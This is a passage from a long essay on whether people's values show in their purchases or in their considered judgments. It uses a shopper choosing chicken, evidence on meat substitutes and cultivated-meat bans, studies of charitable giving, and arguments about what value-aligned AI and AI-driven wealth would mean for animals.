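Suppose the chicken from a better farm costs $3 more. Dana would pay $10 to avoid a badly kept bird, but because of the red barn on the cheap chicken's label, she thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that it was badly kept, so avoiding it is worth $2 to her. Her neighbor knows how the bird lived and would also pay $2 to avoid it. Both buy the cheap chicken, so their receipts are identical. Dana would switch if she learned the truth about the farm, but her neighbor already knows it and would not.

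Many shoppers assume that their meat comes from humane farms, so they may resemble Dana here. But some believe this because they have avoided finding out. A person who would really pay $10 to avoid a badly kept bird has a good reason to check the label, so her ignorance is some evidence that she cares less.

### The smoker who wants to quit

The economist John Harsanyi tried to keep preferences as the measure of what people want while correcting them for mistakes. A person's *manifest preferences* are the ones her behavior shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her *true preferences* are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

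Suppose a man smokes a pack a day and says he wants to quit. His behavior shows a preference for smoking. He probably knows the risks already, so more information won't change much, but he might choose differently if he could decide while he wasn't craving a cigarette.

Harry Frankfurt (1971) explained such cases through people's desires about their own desires. He described two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stop. The other is happy with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. They take the same drug equally often, so an observer who looked only at their drug-taking would miss the difference.

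Frankfurt also noticed that wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug so he can understand his patients, but not want to take it. Similarly, Dana might like being someone who is moved by the suffering of chickens, but not want that feeling to determine what she cooks.

For David Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) adds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan explains that these are conditions in which we imagine the thing vividly and fully. So a smoker who wants to want a life without cigarettes already values that life, and it is a value if people who fully imagined it would value it too.

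Some evidence about addiction supports treating cravings differently from values. Holton and Berridge (2014) describe how an addict's desire for the drug becomes independent of the addict's judgment, though they doubt that this leaves addicts with no control over what they do. In *What is it like to be an addict*, the philosopher Owen Flanagan recalls sincerely telling himself, his family and his doctors that he wanted not to use, and then using repeatedly.

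The ethicists Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu are more skeptical. University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy* summarizes their view that addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites, and that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. An addict may promise to quit only because his worried family wants to hear it.

One test would be to offer the smoker a free pill that permanently removed his craving. If he took it, he would be choosing not to want cigarettes, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. If he kept finding reasons to put it off, Foddy and Savulescu's doubt would look more reasonable.

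### Applying the accounts to Dana

Each account needs a different fact about the smoker and about Dana:

| Account | The smoker | Dana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revealed preference | Does he buy cigarettes? | Which chicken does she buy? |
| Harsanyi | Would he smoke if he were calm, informed and careful? | Would she buy this chicken if she knew how it had lived and had time to think? |
| Frankfurt | Does he want his craving to win? | Does she want price and taste to decide, or her concern for the birds? |
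| Lewis | Does he want to want to quit, and would he after fully imagining both lives? | Does she want to want the better chicken, and would she after fully imagining the birds' lives and her own dinners? |

The smoker is an easier case than Dana because he rejects the craving itself. Dana doesn't usually wish that she disliked chicken. She might well refuse a free pill that removed her taste for it, because she enjoys chicken and cooks it for people she loves. She objects to how the bird lived. A pill that made her think of the farm whenever she picked up the cheap tray would better test whether she wants her concern to guide her. Some shoppers would probably refuse that pill too, since some people chose a blank screen over a picture of caged hogs.

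If Dana refused both pills, Frankfurt's and Lewis's accounts would give us little reason to say that she values the birds' welfare more than a cheap dinner. She could still prefer the better chicken if it cost the same. So judging her values by her considered judgments instead of her purchases does not necessarily make her look better.

### Which kind of reflection?

Any account that relies on what Dana would think under better conditions has to say which conditions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there may be no correct choice. Suppose she spends a month either reading about hens and visiting factory farms or staying with a kind family that raises chickens and eats them. She could learn only true things in either case and still reach different conclusions. If she did both, the order might also matter, because the first month could shape how she understood the second.

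It can also be hard to distinguish learning from manipulation. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might consider it brainwashing before she read it and a revelation afterwards. People could disagree in the same way about ten hours of slaughterhouse footage.

We might let Dana choose the procedure herself, but she could be torn about that too. Perhaps she trusts her judgment most when she is calm, yet suspects that anyone who is calm about a caged hen hasn't understood what is happening to it. Asking what procedure she would choose after ideal reflection raises the same problem, because we would first have to decide what counts as ideal reflection. Carlsmith compares this to telling people who disagree about voting systems to settle it by a vote under the best system.

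The canteen diners who ate less meat only briefly after seeing evidence about factory farming are also hard to interpret. A vegetarian could say that they saw clearly for a few days and then forgot, and a meat eater that they were upset for a few days and then recovered their judgment. Lewis's emphasis on imagination seems to favor the vegetarian's reading, while Harsanyi's emphasis on a rational state of mind perhaps favors the meat eater's.

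True preferences, in Harsanyi's sense, may not be decent. A well-informed sadist who reasons carefully can still enjoy cruelty, and Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy and malice separately when adding up what people want. The exclusion is sensible, but it comes from a moral judgment about which preferences should count, not from the requirement that people be well informed and reason carefully.

Reflection is still useful. Carlsmith allows that many procedures for reflection might lead to many of the same conclusions, and suggests treating our imagined better selves as advisers rather than authorities. Most Americans already find cages for hens unacceptable, and it is hard to think of an honest process of reflection that would lead many of them to approve. The question of whether it is wrong to kill a hen that has lived well is much less likely to have a single answer, since thoughtful people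 have disagreed about it for centuries.

Another difficulty is that Dana may never go through any of these procedures. A conclusion she would reach after a month of study can't affect what she buys if she never studies.

### Huckleberry Finn

People's conduct is sometimes better than their principles. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, but when two armed men looking for runaway slaves ask who is on his raft, he lies to protect Jim. Afterward, he thinks he was too weak to do the right thing.

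The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise and wasn't just lucky that his weakness had a good result. While traveling with Jim, Huck has come to see him as a fellow human being, and he acts on that even though he couldn't turn it into an argument. If we took Huck's stated principles as his values, we would miss the best thing about him. LaPiere's hotel owners also behaved better in person than in their letters, though probably for less admirable reasons than Huck's.

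A defender of considered judgments could reply that Huck had never examined his principles, and that with better information he would have rejected slavery. He might have, but that depends on how he examined them. If he had made his views consistent by keeping the ones he felt surest of, he might have given up his sympathy for Jim and kept his belief in property. Reflection works better if people treat their own conduct as evidence that a principle may be wrong.

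Huck's example doesn't excuse every failure to act on a principle. He went against his principles because he had noticed something important that they left out, whereas Dana usually picks the cheap tray because of its price. Someone who insisted that chickens are only food but couldn't leave an injured hen by the road would be more like Huck.

Such mixed cases may not have a yes-or-no answer. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), Schwitzgebel, whose work on ethics professors raised the same problem, treats an attitude as a pattern of dispositions. On this view, whether Dana values chickens depends on how she votes, shops, talks and feels, and if she shows only part of the pattern, she partly values them.

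### What should an AI learn from people?

The dispute becomes practical when engineers want an AI system to act on human values. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that people use the phrase loosely, and that following someone's intentions, desires or values can require different things. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize the common practice of using preferences to represent all three. In one widely used method, people compare a system's answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the system to give answers that this program rates highly.

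Many such methods assume that people usually, but not always, choose what they value more. For a choice between two chickens, the assumption is

P(cheap)/P(better) = exp(β × (U_cheap − U_better))

Here U is how much Dana values each option, and β (beta) is how reliably she picks the one she values more. If she buys the cheap chicken nine times in ten, the left side is 9, so β times the difference in value must be about 2.2. She might have a strong preference and choose carelessly, or a weak one and choose carefully. The equation also holds if β is negative, which would mean she values the better chicken more but reliably picks the one she values less.

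Nobody thinks Dana is trying to frustrate her own goals, but a smoker who keeps acting against his own judgment does something similar in a milder form, and a computer can't identify which of his choices are mistakes from his purchases alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. This seems a reasonable compromise because it still relies on choices but gives less weight to the ones Dana makes with little thought.

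Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so an AI that knows only the preferences can't tell how those preferences apply to something new. If Dana buys chicken because it is cheap and tastes good, she may want cultivated chicken once it is cheaper. If she buys chicken because she thinks of it as natural, she may not. She may also have no fixed way to weigh a hen's suffering against a family dinner, in which case she neither prefers one option nor considers them equal.

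Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and have everyone affected help negotiate those standards. A good shopping assistant would presumably tell Dana what the label means and ask what she wants, rather than keep ordering the cheap chicken because she always has or replace it with lentils because of something she told a pollster. That is sensible, but it leaves open what she values. Hens can't take part in the negotiation, so their treatment would depend on whether the people who do take part consider them.

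Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a much more ambitious target in 2004. Under *coherent extrapolated volition*, a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky gave the example of a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help should give him box B.

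The example is convincing because we know what the man wants and only his belief is wrong. Extrapolating someone's views on animals is harder, because the process may change what she wants, and different ways of extrapolating may change it differently. Restricting the AI to points of agreement helps, but we would still have to choose the process that determines where people agree.

Better information could also undermine values that people now hold confidently. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped our values without regard to whether they were correct. They compare this to discovering that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill that caused the belief. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Some philosophers apply this argument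 to the tendency to favor our own species. If it persuaded Dana, full information would make her care more about chickens, but similar arguments might also weaken her confidence that anything is right or wrong. Dale and Saad also warn that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

### Valuing something and acting on it

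Considered judgment still seems the better account of what people value, as long as we don't rely on a single procedure and we let conduct like Huck's count against a principle. It explains how the smoker can fail by his own standards and how Dana can be wrong about what she is buying, neither of which would be possible if their values were simply whatever they chose.

On Lewis's theory, considered judgments need not predict behavior well. Dana may never be in the conditions in which she would value the birds' welfare. Even if she is, she may want to want the better chicken and still want the cheap one more.

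Suppose that good substitutes have made it easy to give up meat, so that Dana has a 50 percent chance of doing so without further thought and a 73 percent chance after a month of reading. If only one in five people like her does the reading, about 55 percent of them will give up meat. A forecaster who used the 73 percent figure would greatly overestimate how many will, even if it were accurate for how everyone would behave after reflection.

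To find out what Dana values, we should give her accurate information and time to think, ask her in several different ways, and see which answers stay the same. Her receipts are relevant, but they are weak evidence if she misunderstood the label. To predict what she will buy, we should start with her receipts and her reasons for those purchases. Her considered judgment should affect the forecast only to the extent that she is likely to reach it and act on it.

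## Do people act better when it costs less or when they are richer?

Dana is more likely to act on her concern for chickens if doing so requires little sacrifice. That could happen because the kinder option gets cheaper or better, or because Dana gets so rich that she no longer notices the difference in price.

Suppose the better chicken costs $3 more and she buys 150 trays a year. Switching would cost her $450, or 0.9 percent of an income of $50,000. That share would fall to 0.09 percent if the premium dropped to 30 cents, or if the premium stayed at $3 and her income rose to $500,000. Economists often assume that people care about the share of their income they lose. If so, the two changes make switching equally easy.

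Having to give up less and being richer are less alike for other moral choices. A good enough substitute could replace the meat Dana eats but not a gift to a hospital. A larger income would make the gift easier without changing how much she likes meat. So we need separate evidence on what people do when acting well means giving up less and on what they do when they get richer.

### Burgers at the same price

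In December 2018 and January 2019, Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk asked 1,830 American food shoppers to imagine buying burger patties (*Consumer preferences for farm-raised meat, lab-grown meat, and plant-based meat alternatives*). Each person made nine choices between farm-raised beef, two plant-based patties, a lab-grown patty and buying nothing, at prices between $2.99 and $10.49 a pound. They then estimated what people would choose if every patty cost $5 a pound. Among those who bought something, 72 percent would choose beef, 23 percent a plant-based patty and 5 percent the lab-grown one. Beef would keep most of the market even if the price of the alternatives were cut by half.

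Cultivated meat did especially badly. Leaving price aside, an estimated 53 percent of people would rather buy nothing than buy the cultivated patty. In an earlier American survey, about two thirds of respondents said they would probably or definitely try such meat, but trying it once commits a person to very little.

In the same survey, 36 percent of people supported a 10 percent tax on beef to help the environment and animals. At equal prices, these supporters would still choose beef 56 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for those who opposed the tax. Concern made a difference, but a gap between attitudes and behavior remained even without a price difference. Some supporters may have wanted people to eat less beef rather than none, and many had probably never tasted the alternatives.

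A person who buys a plant-based burger hasn't necessarily given up a beef one. In *Consumer Preferences for Beef Alternatives*, Lusk used the same model to project purchases with the alternatives at $9 a pound and beef at $5. About 12 percent of shoppers would buy an alternative, but 43 percent of them would not have bought beef even if the alternatives were unavailable.

Many advocates of meat alternatives have assumed that most people will switch once plant-based meat matches animal meat on price, taste and convenience. Rethink Priorities' *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* (2023), a review by Jacob Peacock, concludes that this is probably false for today's consumers. The results it collects vary a lot:

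| Who was choosing | Real or hypothetical | Share choosing plant-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swedish hamburger eaters, told the product was very meat-like | Hypothetical | 11% |
| American grocery shoppers, Beyond Meat or beef | Hypothetical | 22% |
| Canadians, told all the burgers tasted the same | Hypothetical | 25% |
| Meat eaters in 27 countries, told taste, nutrition and cost were equal | Hypothetical | 41% |
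| Ikea customers worldwide, buying hot dogs | Real | 8% |
| Students in Los Angeles, choosing burritos | Real | 26% |

The 41 percent is probably too high, because the survey raised environmental issues first and made people pick one or the other. In the same survey, 45 percent of Swedes preferred plant-based meat, four times the share in the other Swedish study. More generally, people may make better choices in hypothetical questions than in real life. In one comparison, 59 percent of the meals people said they would choose were meat-free, but only 36 percent of the meals sold were.

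Even the lower figures are well above the share of people who are vegetarian, so equal prices could still change a lot of meals. Sentient Media reports that Chris Bryant, who also studies alternative proteins, considers Peacock's version of the hypothesis too narrow. Peacock's conclusion is limited to today's shoppers. If a quarter of diners switched, the rest would see more people eating plant-based meat, and some of them might follow. But Peacock's revised review, published in *Appetite* in 2026, reached the same conclusion as the first.

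### A burrito trial and the supermarket freezer

The burritos in the table were sold in a dining hall at the University of California, Los Angeles. Students had already paid for the semester's meals, so their choice of filling made almost no difference to what they spent. The university added plant-based ground beef from Impossible Foods, advertised it, and put carbon labels on the menu. Over the next ten weeks, 26 percent of burritos sold were Impossible, 7 percent were vegetable and 67 percent were steak. Vegetable burritos had made up 15 percent before, so about 8 of the Impossible burrito's 26 percentage points may have replaced vegetable burritos rather than steak.

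Across the whole dining hall, the new product made up 11.4 percent of main dishes, but the share containing beef fell by only 3.3 percentage points. Some of that fall may have come from students moving between dining halls, since the hall with the new product served about 16,500 more meals while two other halls served about 21,000 fewer. Across all three halls combined, Rethink Priorities found that Impossible dishes gained 5.0 points, other vegetarian dishes lost 2.6 and beef lost only 0.3. The remaining 2.1 points presumably came from dishes such as chicken. That could matter more for animals than the small fall in beef, because a chicken provides far less meat than a cow.

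The trial wasn't randomized. The Impossible product was ground while the beef was cubed or shredded, so it is hard to tell how closely their tastes matched. Still, the trial shows why sales of a substitute are a poor measure of how much meat it replaces. In one sample of Burger King restaurants, the Impossible burger reached about 15 percent of burger sales, but sales of beef burgers did not fall.

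More recent evidence suggests that simple choice experiments overestimate demand for plant-based burgers. University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Are plant-based foods a threat to the livestock industry?* (2026) describes a study by the economist Christopher Gustafson and colleagues in which people chose from 50 frozen burger products. Only about 10 percent picked a plant-based one, although the researchers had included more of them than a normal shop would stock. When people choose between just two burgers, the share is often 25 to 35 percent. In the 50-product study, two thirds of people considered taste, about half considered price, and just over 10 percent considered the environment. Those who considered the environment were much more likely to choose a plant-based burger.

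Green Alliance's *Recipe for resilience* (2025) reports that British sales of meat alternatives have stalled since 2022, except at the supermarket chain Lidl, where they are growing. Yet 58 percent of people in Britain said they were already trying to eat less meat.

### Do the substitutes taste as good?

People who refuse a plant-based burger may just think it tastes worse, and they are often right. *Open-source benchmarking of plant-based and animal meats* (van den Bedem, Kuhl and Cotto, 2026) reports blind tastings by 2,684 Americans who eat meat. Between November 2024 and January 2025, restaurants in San Francisco and New York served them 121 plant-based products and 14 popular animal products, in dishes such as a burger in a bun. On a scale from 1 to 7, the animal products averaged 5.7, the best plant-based products in each category averaged 5.0, and all plant-based products averaged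 4.3. The animal product had the highest average in all 14 categories.

The difference was large for bacon (2.0 points) and steak (1.5), but only 0.1 for an unbreaded chicken filet. Of the 103 people who tried the best plant-based filet, 40 percent preferred the real chicken, 32 percent preferred the plant-based one and 28 percent had no preference. With so few tasters, we can't tell which one people in general would prefer.

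Plant-based products had 5 to 14 percent of the market in the categories where they tasted closest to meat, and less than 1 percent in the categories where they tasted least like it. Better taste probably explains some of this difference, though companies may also put more effort into improving the products that sell best. Even 14 percent is far below the roughly 50 percent we might expect if shoppers couldn't tell two products apart and had no other reason to prefer one.

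Protein Production Technology reports that 2,183 people who eat animal products blind-tested 98 dairy-free products in 2026 and found that one oat milk for coffee tasted as good as whole milk.

### Why nobody has tested a perfect substitute

The ideal experiment would sell two products that taste the same side by side at the same price, with truthful labels, and record what people bought for a year. Researchers have not run it because, until recently, they had no suitable products to test. Plant-based steak still tastes noticeably different from steak, and cultivated meat is too scarce and expensive.

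People told to imagine a perfect substitute may still expect it to taste worse. In the Canadian study, every participant read that the burgers tasted the same, but only 8 percent believed it. Many of the others may have chosen beef for that reason. A blind tasting removes this expectation, but it also hides which product came from an animal, so people can't act on any concern about that.

Labels also change how food tastes to people, sometimes for the better. In a French experiment, 102 people liked a plant-based sausage somewhat more after seeing the packaging, but still strongly preferred the meat one. In an American experiment, people ranked a Beyond burger lower when they knew what it was, but still ranked the Impossible burger first.

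Suppose Dana knows from experience that a plant-based filet tastes the same as her usual chicken, and it costs the same, but she still buys the chicken. She might think the filet is unhealthy, expect her family to complain, or pick up the usual tray without looking. Acting well would then still take effort or have drawbacks for her, even with price and taste equal. But she might also want her dinner to have come from an animal, as some people want a mined diamond rather than an identical one from a laboratory, and then no substitute will satisfy her. We can't tell from existing studies how many people are like this, though a shop could start to find out with the plant-based filet or oat milk.

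### The laws against cultivated meat

Cultivated meat might satisfy people who want real animal flesh, since it consists of animal cells. But several governments have banned it before most people have had a chance to buy any. *Lab-grown meat could still be a long way from widespread availability* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the only cultivated meat on sale in the United States was salmon, at four restaurants. A scientist at the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternative proteins, told O'Brien not to expect cultivated meat in national supermarket chains within five years.

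By then eight American states had passed bans. Neeley (2026), in *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal*, lists seven, and South Dakota became the eighth in March 2026.

| Place | Law |
| --- | --- |
| Italy | National ban, passed in 2023 |
| Florida and Alabama | Bans on making and selling it, passed in 2024 |
| Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska | Bans passed in 2025 |
| Indiana | Two-year ban, signed in May 2025 |
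| Texas | Temporary ban on sales, with research still allowed |
| South Dakota | Ban from July 2026 to June 2031 |
| Arizona | Sales allowed if the package says the meat came from cultivated cells, signed in June 2026 |

Violating South Dakota's moratorium on lab-grown meat can bring up to 30 days in jail and a $500 fine (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*). Arizona legislators considered a ban with prison terms of up to 18 months (Green Queen, *South Dakota Becomes Eighth US State to Ban Cultivated Meat*), but the state settled for a labeling rule (Giddens, 2026, *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'*). Other states have also stopped short of bans. Ohio barred schools and universities from buying cultivated meat, and Wisconsin's governor vetoed a bill on labels and school meals (CSG Midwest, 2026, *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across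 the Midwest*).

Lawmakers have given several reasons for banning cultivated meat. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, presented the ban as protection for the state's farmers. Southeast AgNet's *Florida Fake Meat Ban Withstands Appeals Court Challenge* (2026) quotes the state's agriculture commissioner calling the products "untested, synthetic". Julie Auch, who proposed a permanent ban in South Dakota, feared that people who blame livestock for environmental damage were trying to destroy the industry. Another South Dakota legislator described a petri dish "full of hormones and sludge". Italy's reason was to protect tradition, according to Species Unite's *Another US state bans cultivated meat*.

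Producers' interests probably explain more of these laws than public attachment to animal farming does. DeSantis said openly that the law was for farmers, and Food Safety News (2025) describes restrictions in several states as protecting their own animal agriculture. Upside Foods, which makes cultivated chicken, is suing Florida, partly because it says the ban unfairly favors local businesses. In March 2026, a federal appeals court left the ban in force while that claim continues. Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026) reports that one judge compared the ban to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat. States can evidently ban a food that could make slaughter unnecessary under the same power they use to ban foods for cruelty.

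However, not all producers want bans. The South Dakota Cattlemen's Association testified against a permanent one, saying that cultivated meat was no competition for real beef and that consumers didn't need the government to tell them so. The governor, Larry Rhoden, vetoed that bill because he thought lawmakers shouldn't ban a product just because they dislike it, then signed the five-year version to allow more research. The bans also don't cover plant-based burgers, which people can actually buy instead of beef. Lawmakers who cared only about competition would have had more reason to start with those. Cultivated meat seems to bother some of them because it is strange. In the experiment with imaginary candidates, American voters slightly favored candidates who wanted to ban it.

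But a ban on cultivated meat costs voters almost nothing while there is none to buy, so support for it is as poor a measure of what they would sacrifice for traditional farming as a quick poll is of what they would sacrifice for animals. Once cultivated chicken is good and costs half as much as ordinary chicken, keeping the ban will mean paying more for dinner. The history of margarine suggests that shoppers might then get the cheaper product eventually, but only after producers had held it back for decades. Congress taxed margarine in 1886 to protect butter, and dairy states added restrictions of their own. The federal tax lasted until 1950, and Wisconsin did not allow shops to sell yellow margarine until 1967.

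### Richer people eat more meat, up to a point

As poor countries grow richer, their people usually eat more meat. According to United Nations figures, the meat supply in China rose from less than 4 kilograms per person in 1961 to more than 60 in recent years. The Chinese ate little meat in 1961 because they couldn't afford it, not because they cared more about animals. Indians have also become much richer but still eat very little meat, so religion and custom can hold consumption down.

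The rise in meat consumption does seem to stop. *Are We Approaching Peak Meat Consumption?* (Whitton et al., 2021) compared 35 countries between 2000 and 2019 and found that beyond about $40,000 of national income per person, further growth no longer came with higher meat consumption. People may be eating less because of worries about animals, health or the climate. But they may just be eating as much meat as they want, in which case consumption would level off without any moral reason.

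In the United States, Van Loo and colleagues found no significant effect of income on which burger people would choose at equal prices. Households earning more than $120,000 a year chose beef 2.8 percentage points less often than those earning under $40,000, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that being rich doesn't by itself make people want to eat fewer animals. Because the prices were equal, the comparison doesn't show whether richer people would pay more for an alternative.

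Wealth could do more to improve how farms treat animals. Woolley estimates that the typical Californian shopper would pay only 11 cents of the $1.06 premium on cage-free eggs. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, a shopper ten times richer would pay $1.10, just enough to switch. But economists who study environmental benefits usually find that willingness to pay rises more slowly than income. If it rose only with the square root of income, the shopper would have to be about 93 times richer. Halving the premium would reduce that to about 23 times, so shoppers would switch much sooner than if they had to rely on economic growth alone.

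### Do the rich give a larger share?

Giving away a tenth of an income takes more dollars as the income grows, so a richer person doesn't necessarily find it any easier. Whether she gives a larger share depends on how her concern changes with the size of the gift. Suppose someone earns y, gives away g, and gets satisfaction ln(y − g) from what she keeps. If every extra dollar matters as much to her as the last, because the next stranger needs help as badly as the first, she chooses the gift that maximizes

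ln(y − g) + a·g

where a is how much she cares about a dollar reaching a stranger. The solution is to keep 1/a dollars and give away everything above that. But if she cares less about each extra dollar as her gift grows, perhaps because she already feels generous, she might instead maximize

ln(y − g) + b·ln(g)

and give the fraction b/(1 + b) of her income however much she earns. Two people who each earn $50,000 and give $1,000 can look identical until they become rich:

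| Income | Each dollar given matters equally | Each extra dollar matters less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 | Gives $1,000 (2%) | Gives $1,000 (2%) |
| $500,000 | Gives $451,000 (90%) | Gives $10,000 (2%) |

Most people are much closer to the right-hand column. Giving USA, an annual estimate of American charity, has put total giving at about 2 percent of the economy for most of the past fifty years, while real income per person has more than doubled. Comparisons between rich and poor households at a given time are less clear, but neither of the following studies shows a pattern close to 90 percent. *The Nature and Causes of the U-Shaped Charitable Giving Profile* (James and Sharpe, 2007) found that American households with low and high incomes gave larger shares than those in the middle, and that a small number of very committed givers accounted for the high share among low-income households.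 *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) found that people of higher social class gave a somewhat larger percentage.

Most of the 400 richest Americans have donated less than 5 percent of their fortunes over their lifetimes, according to *Forbes* magazine's scores. If a fortune earns 7 percent a year and its owner gives away 5 percent of it over twenty years, the gifts come to 0.25 percent of the fortune a year, or between 3 and 4 percent of what it earns. A billionaire who gives that much is a little more generous than the average donor, but many give far less. *Forbes* doesn't count money that sits unspent in a donor's foundation, and some billionaires plan to give most of their wealth away when they die. A few, including Warren Buffett and MacKenzie Scott, have already given away far more than 5 percent. Most people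 with similar fortunes haven't, though their wealth would allow it.

The rich may be no more selfish than anyone else. *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor, or Do They Just Have More Money?* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2017) reports an experiment in which researchers delivered envelopes to the wrong homes in a Dutch city. Residents could see that some contained cash. Rich households passed on more of the envelopes to the intended recipient than poor households did. But once the researchers accounted for how badly the poor needed the money and how much financial strain they were under, they found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others. This is good evidence that people behave better when they miss the money less. However, the sum was small and belonged to someone else, and returning it is much easier than giving away a tenth of one's income.

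### What 200 people did with $10,000

In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, Dwyer, Brady, Anderson and Dunn (2023) studied 200 people who each received $10,000 from two wealthy donors. The recipients lived in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, and had three months to spend the money. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others. The researchers asked half to post about their spending on Twitter and half to keep it private, and the two groups were about equally generous. The recipients don't seem to have been giving mainly to impress the public, although the researchers knew how both groups spent the money.

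Only about $1,700 of the $6,400 went to charity. Most of the other $4,700 probably went to people the recipients knew, such as relatives and friends. That is generous too, but it is weak evidence of concern for distant strangers, because a parent who spends a windfall on her daughter's school fees may care about nobody outside the family. Still, $1,700 is 17 percent of the original $10,000, while Americans give only about 2 percent of GDP to charity.

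I doubt that people would give away 17 percent of a permanently higher income. The $10,000 was a surprise, and people often spend a windfall more freely than their wages. The recipients also couldn't save the money, and getting a large gift from strangers may have made them want to pass some of it on. When a salary doubles, the family usually moves to a bigger house, and within a few years the money no longer feels spare. The share that Americans give has stayed flat for fifty years, which is better evidence of how people respond to a lasting rise in income, although it doesn't show what they would do with incomes far beyond any that ordinary people have had.

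### Which costs would abundance remove?

Price seems to be the easiest obstacle to remove, but it was often not the only one. When plant-based burgers cost the same as beef, most people still choose beef, some for the taste and others for reasons a better recipe wouldn't address.

| What acting well costs | If substitutes get cheaper and better | If people get richer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A higher price | Removes it | Makes it matter less |
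| Taste | Removes it if they taste as good | Little effect |
| Habit, family and distrust of new food | Probably reduces them slowly, as more people switch | Little effect |
| Noticing and checking how food was made | Reduces it only if the kinder product becomes the usual one | Little effect |
| Giving money to strangers | No effect | Makes a fixed sum easier to give, but not a fixed share |

Better treatment of farm animals therefore looks like the most likely gain from wealth alone, since the main obstacle to buying higher-welfare chicken is its price. Wealth alone is much less likely to end slaughter, because people would also have to accept a substitute and lawmakers would have to let shops sell it.

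## What would humans do with the wealth that advanced AI could bring?

The increases in income that researchers have studied are tiny compared with what some writers expect from advanced AI. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by the AI research group Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suppose that society's decision-makers will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. People that rich could replace every factory farm without noticing the cost, but they could also build far more of them.

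In December 2023, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, predicted that people would spend most of the wealth from advanced AI on themselves. He was addressing people who cared about AI alignment, some of whom talked as if aligned AI would also be benevolent. Barnett defined alignment as getting AI systems to try to do what people want, and argued that AI could be aligned in this sense without being benevolent.

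### From obedient AI to private spending

An AI system that does what its owner wants is like a hired worker who costs very little. If everyone has thousands of them, Barnett reasoned, everyone gets much richer, and the future depends on what people choose to buy. Gifts and charity made up 3.1 percent of American household spending in 2019, according to government data, while most of the rest went to housing, vehicles and other things for the household. Americans are already many times richer than their ancestors a few centuries ago, and the extra wealth has not made them selfless. Barnett therefore expected people with AI to keep spending mainly on themselves, their families and their friends.

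Companies could try to build AI that worked for all of humanity, or for everything that can suffer, but Barnett thought few customers would want it. People who hire a gardener want their own garden weeded, not the whole town's. An obedient AI would probably follow the law and ordinary moral rules, but those rules permit factory farming.

Barnett did not think selfish spending was bad in itself, because if everyone is rich, people may be just as happy buying things for themselves as for one another. The danger is to animals, AIs and anyone else who can suffer but has no money. Many meat eaters privately admit that they don't like causing animals to suffer, but they keep eating meat because they enjoy it. Barnett thought selfish wants usually outweigh concern for others when the two seriously conflict. He concluded that humans with aligned AI might cause enormous suffering, and that solving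 alignment could even do more harm than good.

Barnett conceded that people might one day be able to avoid causing suffering without giving much up, but he saw no guarantee of it. If AI systems work better, or cost less to train, when they are able to suffer, their owners would have a reason to build them that way, much as egg producers have a reason to use cages. He considered this at least somewhat likely.

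The 3.1 percent figure is a rough measure of concern for others. It overstates concern for strangers because it includes presents to friends, but it leaves out what people pay because of laws they voted for. When Californians pay more for eggs because they banned cages, the extra counts as grocery spending. Barnett's inference from meat has a similar weakness, because many shoppers who won't choose to pay more for kinder farming will vote for laws that make everyone pay more.

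People could also pass laws against making AIs that suffer. Suppose AI makes everyone 100 times richer, and systems that can't suffer cost 10 percent more to do the same work. A law requiring such systems would still leave people about 91 times richer. But a company that switched alone would lose customers to its rivals, and a country that passed the law alone might lose companies. Washington's voters faced a similar problem when they rejected the carbon tax, which would have cost them about 1 percent of their incomes.

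There may also be less pressure to pass such a law. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much past moral progress happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. The roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day can't do this. Digital minds might not do it either, because engineers could design them never to complain about serving people.

### Could people ever have enough?

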